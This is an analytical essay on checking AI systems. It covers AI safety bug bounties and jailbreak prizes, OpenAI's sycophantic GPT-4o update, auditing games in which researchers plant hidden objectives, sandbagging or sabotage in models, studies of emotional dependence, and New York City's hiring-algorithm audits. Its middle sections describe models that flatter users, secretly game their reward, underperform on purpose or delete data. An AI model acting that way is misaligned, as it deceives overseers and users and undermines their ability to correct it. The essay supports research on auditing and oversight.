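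OpenAI runs its bounties for biological risks privately. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, cut the number of questions to five and kept the $25,000 prize for the first universal jailbreak. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the prize to $50,000.

Anthropic has also expanded its bounties since its 2024 offer. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, reports rewards of up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks that make its models answer a fixed set of harmful biological questions. Entrants need approval and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In July 2026 Anthropic added a bounty for jailbreaks that unlock hacking skills. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, explains that Anthropic grades each report on several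 scales, including how widely known the technique is, how easily someone could turn it into a tool, and whether it unlocks one request or everything the attacker asks for afterwards.

| Bounty | What earns the top reward | Maximum | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | An exceptional critical security flaw | $100,000 before bonuses | Independent researchers |
| OpenAI, safety | A severe, consistently reproducible failure | $7,500 | Public applicants |
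| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak on set questions | $50,000 | Approved applicants |
| Anthropic, biology | A new jailbreak on set questions | $35,000 | Approved applicants |

The developers disclose little about results. A few days after the safety bounty opened, DIGIT, a technology news site, found that OpenAI had rewarded two reports, with an average payment of $500. By then OpenAI had rewarded 417 reports through its security bounty, with a recent average of about $591. Some months later, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* gave a total of six rewarded safety reports and a recent average of $250, the minimum payment. The essay dates the safety bounty to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it as new in March 2026. When OpenAI doubled the biological prize, it did not say how many people had entered the earlier rounds or whether anyone had won.

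### What an unclaimed bounty shows

A valid bounty claim proves that a failure exists, but an unclaimed bounty is much weaker evidence that there are no failures, because people may have searched and found nothing or may have barely searched.

An unclaimed bounty can be weak evidence that a system is secure. In Guo and colleagues' study, workers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks against the monitored system. If every task were equally hard and the workers succeeded independently, the chance that all 17 would fail on a given combination, leaving its bounty unclaimed, would be 0.929¹⁷, or about 29%.

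An unclaimed bounty is stronger evidence that a system is secure when more people have tried to claim it. After 20 independent failures, a reader can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of similar attackers would succeed. After 300 failures, the figure is about 1%. Readers can't do this calculation unless the organiser publishes the number of serious entrants. The result also applies only to attackers like those who entered, with the time and tools they had, and not to, for example, a government laboratory that could work on the attack for a year.

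The prize may also be too small to attract much work. If an expert sees a 5% chance of winning a $25,000 bounty, the attempt is worth $1,250 to her on average. She could earn that in nine hours elsewhere at $139 an hour, the rate Zhang and colleagues paid. Doubling the prize raises this to 18 hours, which is still little time to find a flaw in a heavily defended system. Some people would work longer out of curiosity or concern, but the organiser can't count on them.

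If confidentiality rules prevent winners from speaking and the developer doesn't disclose successful attacks, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has claimed a bounty.

### Failures that earn nothing

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that these schemes are too narrow. It mainly objects that the 50% rule in OpenAI's safety bounty is too strict, because a failure can do serious damage even if it occurs in a single situation. It also objects to the exclusion of dangerous content. The platform's rules, which the essay quotes, describe such cases as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Google's bounty is similarly selective. It pays up to $20,000, mostly for cases where AI systems take rogue actions or leak data, and excludes invented facts and jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content.

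The essay offers three explanations for OpenAI's six small rewards. OpenAI's systems may already be robust, few people may know about the bounty, or the company may be interpreting the rules narrowly to save money. According to the essay, the first is the most likely. However, the published figures fit all three, because OpenAI does not disclose which submissions it rejects or why.

Prize contests can also miss harms because they ask for new flaws. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in a public contest to find new flaws in two downloadable models. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, points out that the demand for novelty directed attention away from known harms, such as misinformation and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. Prize winners also have no power to make a developer fix what they find, and Weedon found it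 unclear whether OpenAI had dealt with the known problems or how it would act on the new ones.

OpenAI's safety bounty partly addresses that last point, because its case-by-case clause favours failures with a clear fix. This probably makes correction more likely after a report, but it also discourages people from reporting the failures hardest to correct.

### Whether a bounty needs a clear trigger

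The usual reply to this criticism is that a bounty can't work unless the judge can verify the claims. Otherwise the developer must pay for made-up claims or reject honest ones, and either would ruin the scheme. Experience with ordinary software supports this. Clubic reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving a large number of unreliable reports, many of them written with AI. Even a report that earns nothing takes time to check.

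But a failure can be infrequent and still verifiable. If a planted instruction hijacks an agent 5% of the time, an attacker who tries it on 20 users has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming independent results (1 − 0.95²⁰). A judge who runs the attack 200 times should see about ten successes, enough to rule out a fluke. The need for proof therefore doesn't justify a 50% threshold, though attacks that succeed more often take fewer runs to confirm. OpenAI may be more flexible than its announcement suggests, since the platform rules let it accept high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher shows that the result was not a fluke.

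A behavior that truly occurs only once is harder to assess. The developer may have a record of the conversation, which would prove that the behavior occurred but not why. If such records earned large rewards, people could run thousands of conversations and submit the strangest. Paying a small amount for the report, and more if the developer found a cause, would reduce that temptation, but the developer would still have to investigate.

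Disputed cases need a judge whom both sides trust, and a contest can provide one. Weedon notes that entrants in the $500,000 contest submitted their findings to a judging panel, and that OpenAI invited flaws that were "subtle, long-horizon, or deeply hidden". A panel can compare evidence that no program could score. If the organiser must also pay out the whole prize fund, it saves no money by rejecting entries. Contests can therefore pay for findings that are not clear-cut failures, although judging them is slower and the decisions are more open to dispute.

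The reply is strongest for diffuse harms. A person who suspects that months of conversation make users more isolated needs a study of many users, because no single report could establish it. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* also notes that any accounts used as victims must be test accounts belonging to the researcher. This protects real users, but test accounts can't show whether people become more isolated. A salary or research grant is a more practical way to fund such a study than a prize. Developers who accept this argument should not present a lack of bounty reports as evidence about harms the bounty could not detect.

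### Attackers who work for reputation

A second reply is that many people would attack models without being paid. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* observes that people already look for safety failures and post them on Twitter for fun. A dramatic jailbreak of a famous model also brings attention, and academic researchers can publish papers about one. If enough skilled people are already motivated in these ways, the main effect of a bounty is to change whom they tell first about the failures they find.

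A private report would still be worth something, since it gives the developer time to fix a problem before others copy it. But attackers need to be able to talk about their work to gain a reputation from it. Under OpenAI's agreement for the biological bounty, a successful attacker gives up that benefit, so the prize has to make up for it as well as pay for the hours. The fact that people attack models publicly for free is therefore a poor reason to keep such prizes small.

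Researchers who want to build a reputation also have reason to look for many of the same failures that bounties reward. A screenshot of a chatbot giving an outrageous answer spreads easily, whereas a gradual change in thousands of users takes months to document and may convince nobody. Academics do earn credit for slow studies, but they often need data that only the developer has. In November 2026, OpenAI more than quadrupled the typical reward for serious flaws in its security bounty, which suggests that it does not expect reputation to motivate researchers enough, even for clear-cut flaws.

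## Two harms that were hard to see: a flattering chatbot and a planted objective

OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties mostly pay for failures that a judge can confirm from a demonstration. Two cases from 2025 involved faults that were much harder to demonstrate. In April, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, although some of its own testers had doubts. Separately, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and had teams of auditors look for it. Staff and researchers did the checking in these cases, rather than bounty hunters, which makes it easier to see problems that don't come from how testers are paid.

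### What OpenAI tested before the April update

The update changed GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

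OpenAI describes four kinds of check before a release:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed datasets | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally looked good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Included no test for sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |
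| Hands-on sessions with internal experts | How the model felt to use | Some experts said it "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance and the model's tendency to mirror its users, but it had not made their work part of its pre-release checks. It reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and risky new features, so a routine update like this one may not have been red-teamed.

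OpenAI attributes the flattery to how it trained the April update. During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

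The trial with users then relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings again. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to score well on them, so the trial was a poor check on the training.

### What the testers noticed

According to OpenAI, none of the hands-on testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, though the company had been discussing the risk for some time. Some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. The update had good test results, and OpenAI released it despite a few people's subjective impressions because users in the trial had liked the model. The company later called this the wrong decision.

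The New York Times gave the testers more credit. According to its reporting, cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management preferred it because users in the trial came back more often.

In both accounts, favourable numbers outweighed human doubts. The accounts differ on whether the testers had identified the harm, and the remedy depends on which is right. Testers who can name the problem need the power to stop a release, while those who only feel vaguely uneasy need more time to work out why.

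Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and user trials overrule the experts, though this is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often its experts felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and the usefulness of their unease depends on that figure. Suppose one update in five is seriously flawed and experts feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed ones. If they also feel uneasy about half of the good ones, their unease raises the probability of a serious flaw only from 20% to 29%. If they feel uneasy about a tenth of the good ones, it raises the probability to 67%. OpenAI could estimate the figure for its own staff by recording their impressions before each release. Even a 29% chance of a serious flaw might justify delaying an update by a week when hundreds of millions of people will use it.

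### How OpenAI corrected it

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see from early usage and users' complaints that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

But the update may not have been the whole problem. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times report, describes an influx of strange emails to OpenAI's leaders in March, before the update, from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to The Decoder, the version OpenAI restored was from March.

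OpenAI also promised to treat personality, deception and similar faults as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trial looks good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision. These commitments address the weakness fairly directly. However, OpenAI still decides how much its testers' doubts count against its own usage figures, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if it favored the figures again.

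### Four teams look for a hidden aim

With GPT-4o, it is unclear whether the testers failed to recognise the harm or management ignored their warnings. An auditing game avoids this uncertainty. Researchers give a model a known fault, hide it, and test whether auditors who have not been told what it is can find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to keep this aim secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams detected the hidden objective.

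The game tested the teams' ability and access separately from their incentives. The teams wanted to find the fault, knew that there was one, and had no client who would be upset by what they found. A commercial auditor may lack any of these advantages. If auditors who want to find a fault still miss it, changing how they are paid will not help much unless the money buys more time, skill or access.

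Three successes out of four is encouraging, but four teams are too few to establish a detection rate. The result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The researchers can't repeat the test with the same people because they now know the answer, and other expert auditors are scarce.

Anthropic therefore built an automated auditor and gave it the same puzzle. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the auditor found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its early guesses. When the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The tools for inspecting the model's internal workings and searching its training data were important, and an outside evaluator who can only chat with a model has neither.

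The software is an imperfect substitute for people because it loses track of long investigations in ways a person would not. The researchers had also used this puzzle while developing the software, which may have inflated the result.

### Detection rates in later studies

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a much less encouraging game. A model sandbags when it scores below its real ability on a test, which could make it look less dangerous than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute and two partners gave five models, two of which sandbagged, to a team of three or four auditors. The auditors could examine the models themselves, not just chat with them.

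After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five models correctly. They judged each of the three benign models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging. They wrote that they were confident only one model should be deployed, and that model was a sandbagger.

The researchers then gave the team another 80 person-hours and let it retrain the models. The team caught the sandbagger it had previously cleared, but lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other one. It finished with two correct verdicts out of five, while random guessing would average two and a half. Taylor and colleagues had only one auditing team and warn against inferring a general detection rate from its results. The auditors' opponents were also deliberately trying to fool them, so the result may understate how well auditors can detect faults that arise by accident.

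Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on a single correct answer from a test brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. The training sometimes improved benign models too, so improvement was not reliable proof of sandbagging. They still recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging that may be present. Developers can do this even if no auditor has established that a model is sandbagging.

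Anthropic had better results with models that did not hide their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a single researcher examined five models with the help of automated tests. Training had made three of them sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. The researcher classified all five correctly within the two hours allowed.

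The automated auditor alone had detected only one of the three saboteurs. It held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and its average scores for the other two looked much like those for the benign models. Yet it had scored and summarised most of the incriminating conversations correctly. The software then averaged those scores with thousands of others, which hid the evidence until the researcher read the conversations with the worst scores. OpenAI could have missed the sycophancy in a similar way, since an average approval rating can be high even when a small number of conversations are very bad.

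The largest comparison is AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an automated investigator examine each model 16 times. The investigator could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool. Success also depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged across all the tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest.

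Some of the planted behaviours resemble the fault in GPT-4o. The investigator reliably noticed flattery because it appeared in ordinary answers. It was much worse at noticing when models gave way to users who were wrong, identifying this behaviour in only 17 of 64 attempts. Giving way is probably the more dangerous part of sycophancy, and a tester who asks sensible questions may never see it.

Giving the investigator summaries of conversations that another automated tool had held with the model raised that number to 41. But with the same summaries, the investigator found a bias about animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts, down from 60. It relied on the summaries and questioned the models about a third as often. Human auditors might also look in fewer places if a buyer gives them the developer's own test results to save time, though nobody has shown this.

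| Study | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | 3 of 4 teams found the aim |
| Anthropic | Automated auditors, same puzzle | 13% of attempts alone, 42% with pooled findings |
| Taylor and colleagues | One human team | 1 of 5 models classified correctly, later 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One person with an automated auditor | 5 of 5 models classified correctly |
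| Sheshadri and colleagues | Automated investigator | 35.5% of attempts, or 58.0% with the best tool |

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a newer technique that worked on all seven AuditBench models the researchers tried it on. They had first screened 13 models, keeping only those that showed their planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. The result is therefore good evidence about faults that show up often under the right conditions, but little evidence about rarer ones.

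### What a clean report is worth

These detection rates matter most to somebody reading a report that found nothing. Let p be the probability that a harm is present before the check, and d the probability that the check finds and reports the harm if it is there. If the check never raises a false alarm, the probability that the harm is present despite a clean report is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The top line is the chance that the harm exists and the auditor missed it. The bottom line is the chance of getting a clean report for any reason. Starting from a 20% probability of harm, the formula gives:

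| Chance that the check detects the harm | Probability of harm after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 75% | 5.9% |
| 58% | 9.5% |
| 35.5% | 13.9% |
| 10% | 18.4% |

A clean report is very informative if the check catches nine harms in ten, but the reader learns almost nothing from it if the check catches only one in ten, however many hours the auditor worked. The middle rows use the success rates of the four human teams and of the AuditBench investigator only as illustrations. A real auditor's rate could be quite different and will vary with the kind of harm.

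The auditor's incentives also affect d, because d is the chance that a harm is both found and reported. Suppose an auditor finds 90% of harms but reports only half of those because she fears losing the client. Her d is then 45%, and the probability of harm after a clean report is 12%.

False alarms need a further term. If f is the probability that the check raises an alarm about a harmless model, the formula becomes

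p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

When d equals f, the answer is p, so the report carries no information. The auditors in the sandbagging game did worse than that at first. They flagged all three benign models and one of the two sandbaggers, and cleared only the other sandbagger.

Several checks that find no harm are more reassuring than one only if they have different weaknesses. If the probability of harm is 20% and three independent checks that each catch half of all harms find nothing, the probability falls to 3%. If all three miss exactly the same half, it falls only to 11%, the same as after one check. OpenAI's automated tests and user trial both gave good results, but neither measured sycophancy, so having both was not much more reassuring than having one.

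Buyers rarely know d. They could estimate it by occasionally giving an evaluator a model with a known hidden fault, as in the auditing games. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, this would give buyers a signal of effort on hidden harms that they could reward. The test would measure only skill at finding the sorts of fault people know how to plant, and Sheshadri and colleagues caution that these may be easier to find than faults that develop by themselves. An evaluator who recognised the test model would also work harder on it than on the others. Still, a buyer would learn more from a rough estimate of d than from a count of hours or prompts.

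### Measuring emotional dependence over time

An auditor can look for a planted fault in the model itself, but emotional dependence develops in the users, so somebody has to follow those users over time to see it.

Researchers already have ways to measure it. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) presents a questionnaire that includes asking people whether they would feel sad and anxious about losing their emotional connection with an AI. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looks for signs in conversations with companion chatbots, such as a user repeatedly bringing personal troubles to the chatbot for reassurance. The problem also extends beyond companion apps. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found emotional effects even though very few participants used chatbots for companionship.

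*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes a study, done in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. According to *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), those who used it more heavily were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out that the study also had no control group, so changes in loneliness over the month may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

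Four weeks is also short, and 981 people are too few to study severe cases. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 750,000 of 500 million weekly users, but a study of 981 people would include only one or two of them on average. A trial would need roughly 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate from 0.15% to 0.30%.

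Few academics could recruit that many, but a large developer could do it easily. OpenAI already gives new versions to some users and not others before a release. It could ask both groups the same questions about dependence after one, three and six months. Delaying a release for six months would be expensive, but the company could keep a comparison group on the old version after releasing the new one to everyone else. It could test protective features the same way, such as the break reminders it has added to long sessions.

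OpenAI now tests for the problem, though in a more limited way. In October 2025, its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that emotional reliance would join the company's standard safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* explains that another AI model judges whether an answer breaks the company's rules on unhealthy attachment. The share of acceptable answers rose from 50.7% for the August version of the model to 97.6% for the October version, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

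That is much better than having no such test, and it can block a bad answer before anyone sees it. But it scores answers and does not follow users over time. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists safeguards in long conversations among the things the company still needed to strengthen.

People are paid for parts of this work. OpenAI's staff test answers, and researchers elsewhere have developed questionnaires and run short studies. But there seems to be no regular market for following a chatbot's users for months after a release, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties do not reward it. The developer's commercial interest also complicates this work. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* argues that the business model around chatbots makes people more likely to keep relying on them. If the New York Times is right that return visits helped the April update win approval, OpenAI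 was using a measure that counts a dependent user as a success.

At an assumed 5 dollars per completed questionnaire, three rounds with 32,000 people would cost 480,000 dollars, a modest sum for a company of that size. A regulator could collect the money from the developer and, on the Gujarat model, choose and pay an outside evaluator to analyse the answers. The evaluator would still depend on the developer to assign users to the two groups at random and to hand over the complete records.

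## New York City's required audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires audits of whether hiring software selects people of one sex or race more often than another. This is much easier to measure than emotional dependence on a chatbot, which could take months and thousands of users to assess. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) describe the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

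### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen job applicants or assess staff for promotion in the city. It covers tools that produce a score, ranking or similar output used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's rules define this as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

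Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses a tool. The law applies to an employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each. It does not apply to an employer that gives the same tool's score 30% and an interview 70%, unless the employer can use the score to overrule the interviewer.

An employer with a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer or in the outcome of the audit, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. Most employers lease their tools from software vendors, but the law places no duties on those vendors.

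The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. It does not have to offer them a human reviewer instead, unless another law requires one.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. Job applicants cannot sue under the law. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost up to $547,500 in a year. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not define whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting.

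### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20% and 17%, and the ratio for women is

0.17 / 0.20 = 0.85

The auditor calculates this ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of possible discrimination. In this example, the ratio for women would fall below 0.8 if the tool selected fewer than 160 of them.

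Some tools score candidates and leave the employer to decide who goes forward. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call this unrealistic because employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the top 100 scorers are 80 men and 20 women, and the employer interviews only those 100, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

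The required categories cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or pregnancy. An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

The ratio also doesn't measure the tool's validity, meaning whether it identifies people who can do the job. A program that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 in a large sample but be useless to the employer. Validity also matters in law. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer can defend a disparity by showing that the tool is related to the job and that no method that discriminates less would meet the same need.

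The figures also leave out people who never apply. If a video test discouraged half of the women in the first example from applying, and the tool selected 85 of the remaining 500, the ratio would still be 0.85, even though half as many women were selected. The law itself encourages some people not to apply, since its notices are meant to let applicants avoid employers whose tools they distrust.

### Searching for the audits

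In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, but did not submit applications. Wright and colleagues then checked the students' findings.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
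| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The students often gave up after clicking through well over a dozen pages. Emails to the employers turned up two audits the students had missed.

The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses. Wright and colleagues also included employers whose audits they had already seen in a pilot study, which could have raised the share with audits. The students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies, so they may have undercounted notices.

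The study could count employers that had complied with the law but not those that had broken it, so it does not show that 95% of these employers were in violation. An employer with nothing on its website may not use a covered tool, or may send its notices by email, which is allowed. It may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls outside the law. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have hidden a bad result, or have posted the documents where nobody can find them. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

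Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another company had posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. An outsider can't check such claims without knowing how much weight the employer gives the tool's output.

### A duty to audit without a duty to fix

An employer that finds a ratio of 0.5 can publish it and keep using the tool. National Law Review notes that, according to the city's guidance, employers need not act on the result of an audit. The law relies instead on indirect pressure. Applicants may go elsewhere, employers may demand fairer software, and regulators or lawyers may use the figures in a discrimination case.

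The threat of a discrimination case also gives employers a reason to hide bad results. Wright and colleagues argue that a company may consider it safer to break the city's rule than to publish evidence someone could use against it in court. They say a federal or private case could cost much more than the city's fines. However, the early settlement they cite, over software that rejected older applicants, was for $365,000, less than the maximum fine for a year. The comparison therefore depends on how likely each penalty is.

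Suppose that publishing a bad ratio raises the chance of a $365,000 settlement by 5 percentage points, for an average cost of $18,250. If an employer that withholds the audit has a 2% chance of the maximum fine, its average cost is $10,950. Withholding is cheaper as long as the city imposes the maximum fine on fewer than one in 30 such employers.

There is some evidence that employers withhold unfavorable audits. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law and concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Wright and colleagues report from those interviews that several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. People in the industry also believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had impact ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the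 386 ratios in the audits the students found were that low.

Selective publication would explain that gap, but so would faulty measurement, and the interviews do not show how many audits were withheld. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer their questions, and may have removed the audit only because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

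A New York auditor reports to the employer, which decides whether anyone else sees the result, whereas Gujarat's pollution auditors reported to the regulator. Honest auditing is therefore not enough for reliable oversight in New York, because an accurate report may never become public.

### The auditors and their data

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports and identified 11 auditors. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20% of the reports, and BABL AI produced 16%.

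Employers seldom changed auditors. Thirteen of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024, almost always from the same auditor. Keeping an auditor saves time, but it also lets the auditor expect more fees from a satisfied client. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that future laws consider licensing auditors and preventing "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for an auditor likely to give a good verdict. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed one. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients may not have published the failures.

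Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that they often struggled to get the data they needed, partly because the vendor holds much of it but the employer is the client. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect. An audit may exclude particular periods of past data, as long as the published summary discloses this.

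Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. These could include records pooled from several employers that used the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that apparently shared some underlying results. The rules allow pooling, but a pooled ratio can look acceptable even when one employer's own ratio is poor.

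Another 16% of reports used "test data", which the rules permit when there are too few real records. In one audit, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores. Ratios calculated from random scores will usually show little difference between groups, but they provide no information about the hiring tool.

Missing information about applicants was a more common problem. In 83% of audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has A known applicants, of whom the tool selected S, and another x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

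S / (A + x) and (S + x) / (A + x)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group. The lower limit also assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all. In the example of 170 women selected out of 1,000, adding 300 unknown applicants would give a selection rate for women between 13% and 36%. With the men's rate held at 20%, the impact ratio could range from 0.65 to 1.8.

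Among the published ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test this way, 70% might have been below 0.8. These limits are extreme, because the applicants whose group was unknown are unlikely to all belong to the same one. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%, which is still large for audits that some vendors and employers presented as proof of fairness.

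Even before any adjustment, 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. The earlier study's much lower figure, nine low ratios out of 386 (2.3%), is a share of ratios rather than of audits. The 13 different reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being low, half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. The later study also used a different, much larger sample.

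All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths that of white applicants. The other sets followed no clear pattern.

### How the city checked compliance

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

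The city department reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had posted and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same set and identified at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were real breaches, the department caught at most about 6% of them. Some may have had an innocent explanation, but the difference is too large for that to account for most of it.

The Comptroller attributed the poor reviews to city staff not following procedure. They had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

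The department relied on complaints to start investigations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, and those who suspect it don't know how much weight the employer gave the software's output. Few people are therefore likely to call, and if the test calls were typical, most of those who do would be sent to the wrong place. A low number of complaints is thus poor evidence that employers are obeying the law.

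### What changed in 2026

The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, these include better routing of complaints, training, written procedures and, where appropriate, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could be especially useful because they would let the department see how an employer uses a score instead of accepting the employer's claim that the law does not apply.

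The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes enforcement as much more aggressive in his first ten months. The mayor announced plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450. In September, Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million. The department could now recalculate impact ratios itself if employers gave it the underlying records.

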